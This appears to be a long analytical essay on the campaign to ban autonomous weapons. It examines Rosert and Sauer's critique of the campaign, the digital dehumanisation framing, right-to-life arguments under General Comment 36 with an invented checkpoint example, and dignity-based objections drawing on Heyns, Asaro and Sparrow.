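Landmines posed a different problem because soldiers had used them for decades and considered them lawful, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners collected data from field hospitals, exhibited photographs of the wounded and disputed the mines' military value. When CCW member states agreed only on restrictions, Canada invited states to negotiate a ban elsewhere. Only governments that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority. They finished the treaty within 14 months, without China, India or Russia.

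The campaign against autonomous weapons resembled both predecessors in its expertise, lobbying and size. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. But Rosert and Sauer found that it had copied the landmine campaign's message even though autonomous weapons differ from landmines. The campaign could not show any victims. It is also hard to say which weapons are objectionable, because an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and the same machine may be autonomous at one moment and not the next. The name "killer robots" attracted journalists but made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped opponents to call the talks premature. A critic writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, complained that creating the "killer robots" meme was a central goal of Human Rights Watch's experts as well as its fundraisers.

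Two facts in the comparison also complicate any simple contrast between humanitarian and human rights language, although Rosert and Sauer make little of them. Human Rights Watch helped the campaign against blinding lasers by presenting blinding as a human rights concern, and the campaign led to a protocol in a humanitarian law forum. Rights language had thus served a weapons ban nearly two decades before the robot debate. The landmine campaigners compared mines to weapons of mass destruction because both threatened masses of people, killed indiscriminately and tended to escape control. A humanitarian campaign can evidently raise mass killing and loss of control too, although in this case the loss of control was over mines that soldiers had already laid.

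Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign only with two successful ones, so they cannot show that failed campaigns lacked what these two had. They acknowledge that their method cannot rank the components by importance or identify a combination that guarantees success. Their judgement that too few governments supported a ban in 2020 is also open to doubt, because 30 parties to the CCW supported one, while only 25 had backed the declaration on cluster munitions that preceded a successful treaty process. They attribute the difference to the several European middle powers in the earlier group. Most of the 30 were countries of the global South, and Austria was the only member of the European Union among them. The article discloses that Sauer belongs to ICRAC, so he was assessing a campaign whose aims he shared.

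### Three proposals

Rosert and Sauer recommended that the campaign change its argument, the kind of rule it asked for and its plan for the negotiations.

They wanted the campaign to put human dignity ahead of the danger to civilians, and to ask for a requirement of meaningful human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. A treaty requiring human control would not need to define an autonomous weapon by its appearance or components, and it would still apply when a manufacturer added autonomy to an existing system. The campaign had already begun to move in this direction in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty. The coalition's present position combines the two approaches, with bans on some weapons and rules for the rest.

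Their last proposal was to stay in the CCW and press it to decide by majority vote. They pointed out that the convention decides by consensus out of tradition and that its text does not necessarily require it. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic disagreed. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recommended that interested countries negotiate outside the CCW, in a process with a common purpose, voting, clear deadlines and a commitment to inclusivity. Both proposals would remove the veto. Changing the rules within the CCW would keep the major military powers in the negotiations, but they have the most to lose from the change and strong reason to resist it.

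### The argument that expires

The proposal about dignity goes back to a 2019 article in which Rosert and Sauer objected to the campaign's reliance on the principle of distinction. Their practical objection is that the argument may stop applying as the technology improves. If the weapons are unacceptable because they cannot tell civilians from combatants, a manufacturer can respond by building one that can. Even before then, a government can propose to use the weapons only where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in an area marked out in advance, and campaigners who rely on civilian harm have little reply. States would then restrict how the weapons are used but not ban them completely.

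Rosert and Sauer also object on moral grounds to arguments that focus on civilians, because these imply that it is acceptable for a machine to kill combatants. They argue that a soldier has the same dignity as anyone else, so it is wrong for an algorithm to decide to kill an able-bodied soldier in the middle of a battle. They note that even writers who appeal to dignity often have in mind civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

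If Rosert and Sauer are right, the language of humanitarian law narrowed the campaign's case, and the language of dignity, which belongs more to human rights, was available but underused. The early documents support the first claim. The summary of "Losing Humanity" relied on distinction and did not mention dignity, and in 2013 the campaign moved compliance with humanitarian law to the top of its synopsis of Heyns's report. Rosert and Sauer found the same priorities on the campaign's website in 2019, where the campaign warned that the weapons' lack of human judgement would lead to "tragic mistakes" at the expense of civilians.

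Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the Berlin Statement as an early example of the focus on civilians, but the sentence they quote mentions "peace and international security" first, and most of the statement is about those subjects. They also credit Heyns with raising dignity in 2013, but he made the objection to delegation that year without using the word. They point out that none of the ten guiding principles that the CCW's expert group listed in August 2018 refers to dignity. But governments agreed on that list by consensus in a forum concerned with humanitarian law, so it is poor evidence of what campaigners had been saying.

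This narrowing was not inevitable under humanitarian law. The ban on blinding lasers rests on a different rule, against unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers. That rule was hard to use against autonomous weapons because they don't cause a distinctive injury. A bullet does the same damage whoever or whatever aimed it. Distinction was therefore the obvious choice for campaigners who wanted an established humanitarian rule.

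Rosert and Sauer wanted to revive the delegation objection. They said they favoured using every valid argument, and they listed arms races, escalation and an easier resort to war among the concerns about the weapons. But a campaign that followed their three proposals would say more about soldiers killed by machines without giving those dangers more prominence.

Ivar Vargas Rivas makes a more radical criticism in his University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Stop the killer robots! War humanisers future-proofing the war machine*. He examines how the humanitarian approach to regulating military violence relates to the perpetuation of war, and treats efforts to regulate these weapons as part of a project, begun in the nineteenth century, to make war humane. If campaigners for humane war help war to continue, replacing arguments about distinction with arguments about dignity would not solve the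 problem, since both concern how people are killed.

### Testing the case for dignity

Critics complain that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Amanda Sharkey (2018) found uncertainty about both the word's meaning and its usefulness in this debate. Rosert and Sauer reply that proportionality, unnecessary suffering and civilian status are vague too, and the law of war depends on them. This is true, but governments have already accepted those concepts in treaties and argue about how to apply them, while they can still dispute whether dignity belongs in a weapons treaty at all.

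Rosert and Sauer respond to the objection that they are setting morality against law by arguing that the two overlap and that the moral argument should come first. Campaigners usually connect the two through the Martens clause, which appeals to the dictates of public conscience. Rosert and Sauer consider this worthwhile but risky, because lawyers dispute what the clause means and the discussion soon returns to legal technicalities. Still, people who want a treaty must eventually put their moral claim into legal form. The 2019 article does not fully specify how to do this, but the later proposal to require meaningful human control does.

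Another critic might say that a victim is equally dead whether a human or a machine made the decision. Rosert and Sauer give two answers. The first, which philosophers dispute, is that a death without any human intention behind it is arbitrary and denies the victim recognition as a human being. The second is that if no soldier carries the psychological burden of killing, a society may lose touch with democratic and humanitarian norms. This second answer is a prediction that evidence could support or refute. Dignity was supposed to be the safer argument because it was protected from disputes about consequences, and the prediction gives up some of that protection. It also revives a little of the older worry about war itself, since Heyns had feared that the public would lose interest in wars fought by robots.

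The hardest objection for them is that dignity carries little weight in the CCW, which they admit. They reply that other forums exist and that the public already dislikes the weapons for moral reasons. A year later, however, they advised the campaign to put dignity first and to keep the negotiations in the CCW. These recommendations are in tension. Majority voting would stop a single government from blocking an argument based on dignity, but the convention would still be about humanitarian law, and its diplomats would still have to be persuaded that dignity fell within its scope.

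### Digital dehumanisation

The campaign did change its language, though not quite as Rosert and Sauer had proposed. In the master's thesis *Countering Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Samen (2024) studied the "collective action frames" of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, meaning the ways a movement describes a problem so that people will act on it. Samen divided the campaign's history into formative, active and adaptive periods and analysed qualitatively how the framing developed from one to the next. This kind of study is suited to tracing when new ideas appear, but it cannot establish whether they changed a government's position.

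The most prominent new idea is digital dehumanisation. Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* defines it as a process that reduces humans to data, which is then used to make decisions or take actions that harm their lives. It was a central theme when 68 campaigners from 29 countries met in Costa Rica in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023). Four years earlier, Rosert and Sauer had written that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to "a data point". The campaign may have taken the idea from them, but it was already in circulation. Peter Asaro, a founder of ICRAC, had used "dehumanization" in the title of a 2012 article on the subject.

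The phrase corrected one of the weaknesses that Rosert and Sauer had found. SGI (2023), a Buddhist organisation that took part in the campaign's series on the subject, explained that the phrase presented killer robots as part of present-day reality rather than as an abstract future problem. Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* claims that machines see a person as "just another piece of code". It mentions smart homes, police robot dogs and targeted advertising, which is familiar even to people who have never seen an autonomous weapon.

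It was also meant to attract allies. An article on the Stop Killer Robots website places autonomous weapons at the extreme end of a spectrum of harm and predicts that the idea will appeal to environmentalists and to campaigners for workers' rights or against state surveillance. Targeted advertising and killing by machine both involve processing personal data, but the objection to a machine's decision to kill rests mostly on the killing. A listener who accepts so broad a comparison might wrongly conclude that both have the same remedy, namely better data, fewer errors and a right to complain.

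The new language expresses some of the original fears better than the old language did. It expresses the objection to delegating decisions to machines without relying on the machines making mistakes, and it applies to soldiers as much as to civilians. It also covers policing and surveillance, which humanitarian law leaves out in peacetime, so it could help the campaign keep raising the fear of domestic repression. It has much less to do with arms races or with two automated forces escalating a conflict, because those dangers would remain even if the machines never processed data about people.

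Campaigners have added digital dehumanisation to their older arguments without giving those up. Stop Killer Robots now uses the phrase to explain why the coalition exists, and in the same sentence states its aim of keeping human control over the use of force. Amnesty International UK cited human dignity, violations of the laws of war and of human rights, digital dehumanisation and proliferation in one short statement about a social media filter. Human Rights Watch has kept its older legal and security objections, and in its 2026 statements it treats the need for a treaty as the main point. These texts are therefore better evidence of a change of emphasis than of one frame replacing another.

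### Standing, experience and wording

It is hard to say whether Human Rights Watch's reputation, its experience of the landmine campaign or its argument about civilians moved governments, because the organization brought all three at once. Some of ICRAC's founders had already argued that the weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants, but ICRAC lacked Human Rights Watch's reputation and landmine experience. ICRAC failed to start a diplomatic process by itself, which suggests that the argument was not enough, but does not show whether reputation or experience made the difference.

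Alston's 2010 report provides a partial test. He wrote as a UN expert and gave the right to life as a reason to act early, but governments did not debate the subject until Heyns presented his own report in 2013. By then the campaign existed, which suggests that it made a difference. But Heyns also devoted his whole report to the subject and presented it to the Human Rights Council, while Alston had addressed the General Assembly and covered other matters. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments almost unanimously credit civil society with bringing the weapons into the UN's arms control discussions. This is good evidence that diplomats noticed the campaign, though they were judging its work as a whole rather than its language.

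The case of depleted uranium suggests that the standing of the organisations backing a campaign matters. Its critics also had a humanitarian argument, about damage to health, but neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch took up the issue, and no negotiations on a ban followed. Rosert and Sauer, citing earlier work by Carpenter, describe this as a correlation. The two organisations may have stayed away because they doubted the evidence of harm, in which case the merits of the issue mattered more than Carpenter allows.

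Trust in Human Rights Watch explains better than the force of a new argument why other groups joined so quickly in 2012. Many of the campaigners had worked on landmines and cluster munitions and knew how such a coalition operated. Human Rights Watch also varied its message without visibly losing support. In October 2013, for example, it emphasized the danger of an arms race over the protection of civilians.

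## Legal argument: autonomous weapons and the right to life

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic did not mention the right to life in the summary of *Losing Humanity*, but within two years they had written a report about it, *Shaking the Foundations* (2014). They complained that the debate had concentrated on battlefields and largely ignored the police and security forces who might also use autonomous weapons. Human rights law usually limits killing more strictly than humanitarian law does, so they expected it to be even harder to make the weapons comply with it.

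Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights states that "no one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life", and the dispute is about the word "arbitrarily". Some drafters wanted to list the permitted killings, but the group left the list out to emphasise the prohibition. According to Human Rights Watch, the negotiators took "arbitrary" to cover unjust killings as well as unlawful ones. This broad reading allows two arguments against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch argued that machines would kill people whom nobody was entitled to kill. Heyns raised the possibility that a killing by a machine is arbitrary even if a person could lawfully have killed the same target.

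### Necessity, last resort and proportionality

Human Rights Watch started from the premise that a killing is arbitrary unless it meets certain legal conditions. Outside armed conflict, force must be necessary to protect human life, a last resort, and proportionate to the threat. These conditions come from two UN standards for police, a 1979 code of conduct and a 1990 set of principles on firearms. Neither is a treaty, but the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, read very similar conditions into Article 6 in its *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018.

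The next premise is that applying these conditions takes judgement about a particular person at a particular moment. To decide whether force is necessary, a police officer must judge whether someone really threatens a life. A camera may detect a gun, but the officer also goes by tone of voice, facial expression and body language, which mean different things in different settings. The officer should try to talk the person into giving up, and shoot only as a last resort. To keep the force proportionate, the officer may have to consider the person's background, mental state and demands.

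The last premise is that machines lack this judgement. Human Rights Watch argued that nobody can program a robot for every situation, and that a machine unable to identify with people will misread their intentions. It added that an armed machine could cause the behaviour it misreads, because people may not know how to behave in front of it and may look threatening without meaning to. It also thought that compassion restrains human officers, but admitted that human rights law does not require compassion as such.

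The first two premises are well supported in law. The premise about machines is a prediction, and Human Rights Watch worded it as one. It called compliance "highly unlikely", cited a 2013 letter in which more than 270 scientists and engineers doubted that the technology would be good enough, and conceded that nobody can know where science will lead. It therefore invoked the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible damage. This principle gives governments a reason to act early, but it does not establish that a machine could never meet the three conditions.

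A machine might also meet the requirements for lawful killing without anything like human judgement, by firing only in the rare cases that leave no doubt. Unlike a police officer, who may shoot to save her own life, a machine has no life to save, so it has fewer legitimate reasons to fire and can wait longer. The requirement of last resort is harder to satisfy in this way, because a machine that cannot restrain or arrest anyone has few alternatives to try. In 2014 Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine intelligent enough to "talk down" a dangerous person. Software can now hold a fluent conversation, but calming an armed and frightened person is much harder.

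The argument has changed little since. Human Rights Watch (2025) repeated the three conditions at UN General Assembly consultations in May 2025, where the right to life was on the agenda. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) still relies mainly on the limits of machines when it discusses that right. *Humanity at the Crossroads* (Ali and Ramamurthy, 2025) does the same, arguing that war and policing produce endless situations that nobody could write into a program.

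### Heyns on deliberation

Asaro considered it implicit in humanitarian law that a human being must decide to use lethal force and that nobody may delegate that decision to an automated process. Asaro's claim that a killing without a human decision is inherently arbitrary, which Heyns reported, rests on this requirement. In this argument, a killing is arbitrary if no person has deliberated over it. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human decision, so nobody has deliberated over killing that target, and the killing is arbitrary whoever the target is.

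No step in Asaro's argument concerns sensors or error rates. If engineers built a machine that always met the conditions of necessity, last resort and proportionality, Human Rights Watch's argument from the right to life would fail, but Asaro's would be unaffected.

Heyns supported the idea with examples. The Hague Convention on land warfare requires combatants to have a person in command. Legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. People let machines judge whether a ball has landed out, but not decide court cases. Robots take part in surgery and rescue work, where lives depend on them, but they do not decide to kill anyone. In a statement that Innovation Toronto reproduced, Heyns said that taking any human life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation".

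He gave two reasons why deliberation matters. First, somebody should have to accept responsibility for each life lost. Second, a soldier who stops to think may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill, whereas a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it. In 2013 Heyns had only asked whether killing by machine was inherently wrong. Heyns (2017) concluded that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy, even in circumstances where human rights might otherwise count in favour of autonomous weapons.

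The law on arbitrary killing offers some support for the campaign's argument. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that "arbitrariness" means more than breaking the law and includes a lack of due process. It regards a death sentence after an unfair trial as arbitrary, even if the defendant was guilty. So the way a state decides to kill someone can make the killing arbitrary. But the comparison with a trial is weaker in war, because soldiers don't owe their enemies a hearing before they shoot.

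It is also difficult to say how much deliberation is enough. Soldiers in an ambush fire by reflex, and Heyns allowed for this by referring to deliberation where it is feasible. An artillery crew that shells an enemy position has time to think but may not know who is there. If a person has to consider every individual victim, ordinary artillery fire is arbitrary too. If considering each attack is enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area for ten minutes may have deliberated sufficiently. Heyns acknowledged that people would remain in a "wider loop", in which they set the goals and switch the weapon on, but did not think this settled the matter. The argument therefore depends on a decision about how specific human control has to be, rather than on how well machines perform.

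### The right to life in war

States may not suspend the right to life in wartime, but what counts as an "arbitrary" killing changes. Human Rights Watch accepted the usual view that humanitarian law, as the more specific body of law, largely determines which killings in war are arbitrary. It quoted Manfred Nowak, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, who defined arbitrary killings in war as those that "contradict the humanitarian laws of war". They include killings in indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks and in deliberate attacks on civilians. Proportionality also changes meaning. For police it concerns the threat a person poses, whereas in war it concerns harm to civilians and does not protect the targeted enemy soldier.

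In war, then, the argument of *Shaking the Foundations* reduces to the one in "Losing Humanity", that machines would fail to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian harm. Calling this a matter of the right to life adds little to the rules on whom soldiers may kill, but it adds more to what governments must do before and after an attack. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and whether they considered less harmful alternatives, and that they must investigate suspected violations.

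This argument does not protect an enemy soldier whom the machine identifies correctly. Rosert and Sauer had made the same criticism of campaigners' reliance on distinction. Heyns did want to protect such soldiers, but to turn that moral concern into a claim about arbitrary killing, lawyers would have to argue that some killings are arbitrary even though they comply with every written rule of humanitarian law. The UN Human Rights Committee left a little room for such a claim when it wrote that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law "is, in general, not arbitrary", but it did not say that killing by machine was an exception.

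Diplomats at the CCW, a forum devoted to humanitarian law, also heard testimony on the right to life. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) is adapted from testimony to the convention's meeting of experts in April 2015. The chair, German ambassador Michael Biontino, had asked the speaker whether machines that decide to kill violate the right to life or the Martens clause. The subject could therefore be raised there, although inviting an expert to discuss a right falls far short of writing it into a treaty.

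### Paragraph 65 of General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee dealt with autonomous weapons in a single paragraph of its general comment. The Committee first writes that states must always consider the right to life when they study, develop, buy, sell or use any weapon. It then gives autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" as an example, and writes that developing them raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concludes that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless "it has been established" that using them complies with Article 6 and other applicable law.

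This is a conditional prohibition, which puts the burden of proof on the governments that want the weapons. Heyns did the same in 2013, writing that anyone who wished to deploy them would need "considerable proof". But he wanted states to agree on the rules together, whereas the Committee did not say who must show that a weapon conforms, or with what evidence, so a government could review its own weapon and announce that it had passed. Many states must already review the legality of new weapons, and Heyns noted that these reviews depend on good faith and that nobody can oblige a state to publish the results.

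The general comment's wording is compatible with both arguments. Readers who agree with Human Rights Watch can take "judgment" to mean an ability that machines have so far lacked, and expect the prohibition to end for any weapon that acquires it. Those who agree with Heyns can answer that no weapon will ever conform with Article 6 if nobody deliberates over the killing. The condition "unless it has been established" fits the first reading better, since it would be odd for the Committee to set a test that it believed no weapon could pass. The general comment is an interpretation by experts, which governments may dispute, but it goes beyond expressing concern and states what governments should not do.

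### A checkpoint with invented figures

Suppose that 1,000 drivers approach a police checkpoint in peacetime (the figures are invented). Four are about to set off bombs, and the police can save lives only by shooting them. The other 996 are harmless. Either a human guard or a machine would kill all four attackers, but the guard would also wrongly kill five harmless drivers, and the machine two. "Wrongly" means that a careful officer would have seen that the driver was no threat.

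| Invented figures for 1,000 drivers | Guard | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless drivers killed | 5 | 2 |
| Attackers killed | 4 | 4 |
| Arbitrary killings if only necessity, last resort and proportionality count | 5 | 2 |
| Arbitrary killings if a person must also have deliberated | 5 | 6 |

Under the three conditions that Human Rights Watch used, both the guard and the machine committed violations, because each killed people without necessity. But the machine committed three fewer, so the argument gives the police a reason to prefer it. If the guard had wrongly killed two drivers and the machine five, the same argument would favour the guard. Human Rights Watch could reply that the example assumes a machine could do this well with real people, which it doubts, and that success at one checkpoint does not show how the machine would behave at the next. This reply is fair, but it concerns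 only the machine's performance.

If deliberation is also required, the machine killed the four attackers arbitrarily too. That brings its arbitrary killings to six, compared with five by the guard, assuming that he thought before each shot. With only two attackers, the machine would have killed four people arbitrarily, one fewer than the guard. Heyns, however, did not propose choosing whichever committed fewer violations. He called the question of delegation "an overriding consideration". In his view, even a machine that never shot a harmless driver would be unacceptable, because it would still have killed the attackers without any human decision.

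Both arguments would favour a third arrangement, in which the machine warns the guard and the guard decides. If the warnings reduced his mistakes from five to two, the police would save the same three lives and a person would still have considered each shot. But this would work only if the guard had the time and information to judge the warnings for himself. Heyns doubted that people who only supervise a system could do this, because it can make decisions too fast for them to check.

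### Whether states owe people the safer weapon

Defenders of autonomous weapons think the comparison with the guard is the right one. In their view, as Heyns reported it, the law holds a machine to the standard of the people who would otherwise decide, whose conduct is often poor, and does not require it never to make a mistake. He cited the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman and the roboticist Ronald Arkin for the view that the weapons could make war more humane and save lives on all sides if states kept them within proper bounds. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, published a reply to "Losing Humanity". Human Rights Watch cites him and Jeffrey Thurnher for the claim that engineers could in theory give machines near-human judgement.

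Heyns himself listed several advantages that machines have over soldiers: they do not act out of revenge or prejudice, do not rape, and would not torture anyone unless programmed to. Arkin has proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. If such machines killed fewer innocent people, a state that rejected them would be failing to protect life.

Some writers go further and argue that states might then have a duty to use autonomous weapons. Heyns cited the lawyer Jonathan Herbach for this view and compared it with the position of some human rights groups that armies with "smart" bombs should use them rather than less discriminating ones. General Comment 36 gives the idea some support, because in it the UN Human Rights Committee expects states to plan police operations so as to minimise the risk to life, and to give crowd-control forces effective,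 less lethal equipment. In the checkpoint example, the families of the three drivers killed could ask why the police had kept the guard.

One reply is that a lower rate of error can still produce more deaths. Heyns had warned that robots could reduce the casualties in each war but increase the number of wars. Similarly, if machines were so cheap that the police set up ten checkpoints instead of one, 10,000 drivers would pass through. At the machine's error rate, 20 harmless people would die, compared with five under the guard. The comparison with bombs also assumes that the state would use force anyway. Heyns pointed out that, without autonomous weapons, a government that lacked enough support for sending troops might not use force at all.

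Another reply is that a fault in shared software could lead every machine to fire at the same kind of harmless car on the same day, whereas a tired guard's mistakes are confined to one checkpoint. Heyns also expected the weapons to comply with the law in some settings but not in others. If so, any duty to use them would extend only to settings where they had proved safer.

A government could answer all of these replies with better evidence and stricter rules. It could limit the number of checkpoints, test the software more thoroughly, and use the machines only where they had a good record. Opponents who accept this have an argument for regulating the weapons but not for banning them. Only the demand for deliberation would rule out a machine that was safer in every respect, and in the example, three more innocent people would die if that demand were met.

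It is hard to see how a right to life could require human deliberation even when it leads to more deaths. The UN Human Rights Committee says states must both respect the right, by not killing people arbitrarily, and ensure it, by protecting people from foreseeable threats. A defender of deliberation might say that the duty to respect life comes first, as a state may not execute suspects without trial even to prevent future murders. But in the checkpoint example the state itself does the extra killing, because the guard who shoots the three drivers works for the police. The defender therefore has to say that death by machine is a separate wrong, serious enough to outweigh those lives, and the right to life alone does not explain why it would be. Human Rights Watch seems to have reached a similar view by 2025, when it wrote that human rights problems, including violations of dignity, would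 remain even if technology overcame the difficulty of assessing targets.

### Which fears the right to life can express

The fear of wrongful killing fits the right to life best. The fear of domestic repression fits nearly as well, because the right applies in peacetime and the UN Human Rights Committee generally considers the killing of demonstrators exercising their freedom of assembly to be arbitrary. The objection to delegating killing to machines fits only if a killing needs human deliberation to be lawful. In 2014 Human Rights Watch treated that objection as a matter of dignity and left it out of its chapter on the right to life.

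Arguments about accountability rest mostly on a related right, the right to a remedy, which obliges states to investigate and prosecute serious violations and to provide reparations. Human Rights Watch doubted that victims of autonomous weapons would see anyone punished or receive compensation. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer is generally immune from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. Even without this immunity, many victims could not afford to sue.

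The right to life only partly covers mass killing by a few people. It protects individuals, so a massacre of 10,000 people counts as 10,000 violations whether it took an army or a dozen technicians. But the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect people from armed groups and to reduce the spread of potentially lethal weapons to unauthorised individuals, so a government could violate the right to life by letting autonomous weapons reach criminals or militias.

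General Comment 36 supports a reading of the right to life that could cover arms races and escalation. These look like the hardest concerns to fit, because a right held by individuals seems to need a victim, but the UN Human Rights Committee says a state can violate Article 6 by creating or tolerating a reasonably foreseeable threat to life even if nobody dies. The Committee goes much further on weapons of mass destruction, saying that states must not develop or acquire them and must stop their proliferation, destroy existing stockpiles and protect people against accidental use. It counts efforts to avert war among the most important safeguards of the right to life, and warns that states may be failing in their duty if they do not take all reasonable measures to settle disputes peacefully.

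The right to life covers these dangers in advance only as a general duty of governments, and an individual would find it very difficult to bring a claim about them. Under General Comment 36, a state owes the duty to people within its power or effective control and to people elsewhere whose lives its activities affect directly and foreseeably. Someone who might die years from now, in a war that two automated forces had started by accident, could hardly prove that one government's decision to buy weapons affected them in this way. The duty to protect life may even encourage an arms race, because rival governments can each say they need autonomous weapons to protect their people from the other's.

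The UN Human Rights Committee's demands about proliferation, stockpiles and accidents concern only weapons of mass destruction, although they come immediately after the paragraph on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also kept the arms race outside its argument about rights in 2014, listing it among other concerns and later as something a ban would help prevent. A complete ban would have that effect whatever the reason for adopting it. But if states only had to show that each weapon complied with Article 6, two rivals could keep building compliant weapons for as long as they could afford them.

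## Philosophical argument: autonomous weapons and human dignity

In the checkpoint example, anyone who rejects the safer machine has to explain why being killed by a machine is wrong in itself. Campaigners usually answer that it violates human dignity. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) asked first whether machines can choose targets properly, and then whether they should hold the power of life and death even if they can. On the first question, he accepted a comparison with human soldiers, whose compliance with humanitarian law he called "appallingly low". He imagined experts comparing the results of human and machine targeting. A machine would pass if it consistently did at least as well as people, but he would still have banned it if it was fully autonomous.

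Writers on the subject use the word "dignity" for at least four claims, which start from different premises and would rule out different weapons.

### Four claims about dignity

One argument is that an autonomous weapon treats its victim as an object. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that human beings have a worth beyond any price because they can recognise moral principles and act on them, and that it is therefore wrong to treat them as mere things. The other premise is that an autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits its target profile, so the victim matters only as a match. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms in these weapons "reduce people to data points". Its researcher Bonnie Docherty, quoted in Symons's *Banning killer robots*, says that this happens to soldiers as well as civilians.

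Human Rights Watch also objects that a machine cannot understand what a life is. This objection assumes that a decision to kill can respect the victim only if whoever makes it can grasp the value of a life. Heyns had similarly written in 2013 that machines lack "morality and mortality", in a passage that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) quoted. The objection would no longer apply if a machine ever did understand, but Human Rights Watch rules that out by tying the capacity to being alive. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that a UN research institute placed this objection at the core of the concerns about the weapons.

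Heyns also thought that the target of a machine loses any chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) made a related argument from due process, which he described as a right to question the rules, and how they apply to one's own case, before people who can understand the answer. He concluded that no level of machine performance would justify replacing the human who decides whether to kill. This argument holds in war only if even a soldier who is a lawful target keeps some claim to another person's attention.

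The remaining claim is about the people who send the machines. Heyns argued that people also lose dignity when machines kill in their name, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision and so to act as moral persons. Asaro added that the means people use to change the world become part of it, so a society choosing its weapons also chooses what kind of place it wants to live in. This claim can hold even if the victim suffers no additional wrong.

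### A mine, a missile, a sniper and a perfect machine

Each claim can be tested on weapons and soldiers that people already have opinions about. The table shows whether the claim would be an objection to each one.

| | Victim treated as an object | Killer cannot grasp the value of a life | Victim has no one to appeal to | Society degrades itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | Yes, if the mine is the killer | Yes | Arguably |
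| Cruise missile fired at coordinates | Arguably | No | Yes | Less clearly, since an officer decides |
| Human sniper who feels nothing | Arguably | No, though he makes no use of the ability | Only if he happens to notice | Arguably, if armies train people to be like him |
| Machine that makes no errors and kills only combatants | Yes | Yes, if the machine is the killer | Yes | Yes |

A landmine explodes under a certain weight, whoever is standing on it. Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept that the dignity argument covers mines, and Asaro lists mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the campaign against them was about maimed civilians, so the ban is poor evidence that governments thought mines violated the dignity of the soldiers they killed.

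The cruise missile is a harder case for the dignity argument. An officer who fires one at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who will die there. The missile takes no readings of its victims, so it does not reduce them to data, but this is hardly a more respectful way to die. The victims cannot appeal to anyone. If that is enough to violate dignity, long-range artillery and most bombing violate it too, and the argument's supporters would have to condemn far more than they intend.

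The sniper is a problem for the claim that whoever kills must understand the value of a life. He could understand it, but he doesn't think about it when he fires. If having the capacity is enough, he meets the requirement, though his victim gains nothing from it. If he has to use it, he fails, as does every soldier who has learned to shoot without thinking. The best defence of the claim is that a person with the capacity might still use it. The sniper might see his target light a cigarette and decide not to fire, whereas the machine would only identify the person as a target.

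All four claims count against even a perfect machine, by design. Critics find it strange that an army would have to reject a weapon that spared every civilian. Sharkey doubts that such a weapon will ever exist, because she thinks distinguishing civilians from combatants requires an understanding of human behaviour that machines may never have.

A rule based on dignity could also be too narrow. Suppose a clerk spends a few seconds approving each target on a computer-generated list. A human has made every decision, but the victims are no better off than if a machine had. Asaro foresaw this problem, writing that a badly trained person who only presses a button may be no better than an automaton. He therefore required that the person have time, training and information, and be accountable for the result. These requirements address the problem, but they also extend the objection to some weapons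 that are not autonomous.

### Who does the killing

Several of these answers depend on whether the machine is the killer or only the tool of the person who sent it. Sparrow examined this question closely in *Robots and respect* (2016). He had helped found ICRAC, but he thought critics had underrated the case for the weapons. He expected that machines might distinguish lawful from unlawful targets more reliably than people do in attacks on warships, tanks or aircraft within a defined area. He wanted an objection that would hold even if they did.

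Sparrow began with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. Nagel held that whatever a soldier intentionally does to an enemy must be directed at him as a person, and not just at the situation. Killing can meet this condition, because an attacker who asks whether someone is a combatant is already treating him as a person who might have a right to be left alone. If a machine chooses the target, nobody relates to the victim in this way, and Sparrow thought the lack of any human intention looked "profoundly disrespectful".

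Sparrow then pointed out that this argument treats the robot as the killer, although robots are not moral agents. If the robot is a tool, the relation is between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile, and when soldiers lay a mine, its victim has not even been determined. Sparrow noted that defenders of the weapons also face a problem, because the more they praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions, the less it resembles a simple tool. But he suspected that at least some of the weapons under development would have no agency.

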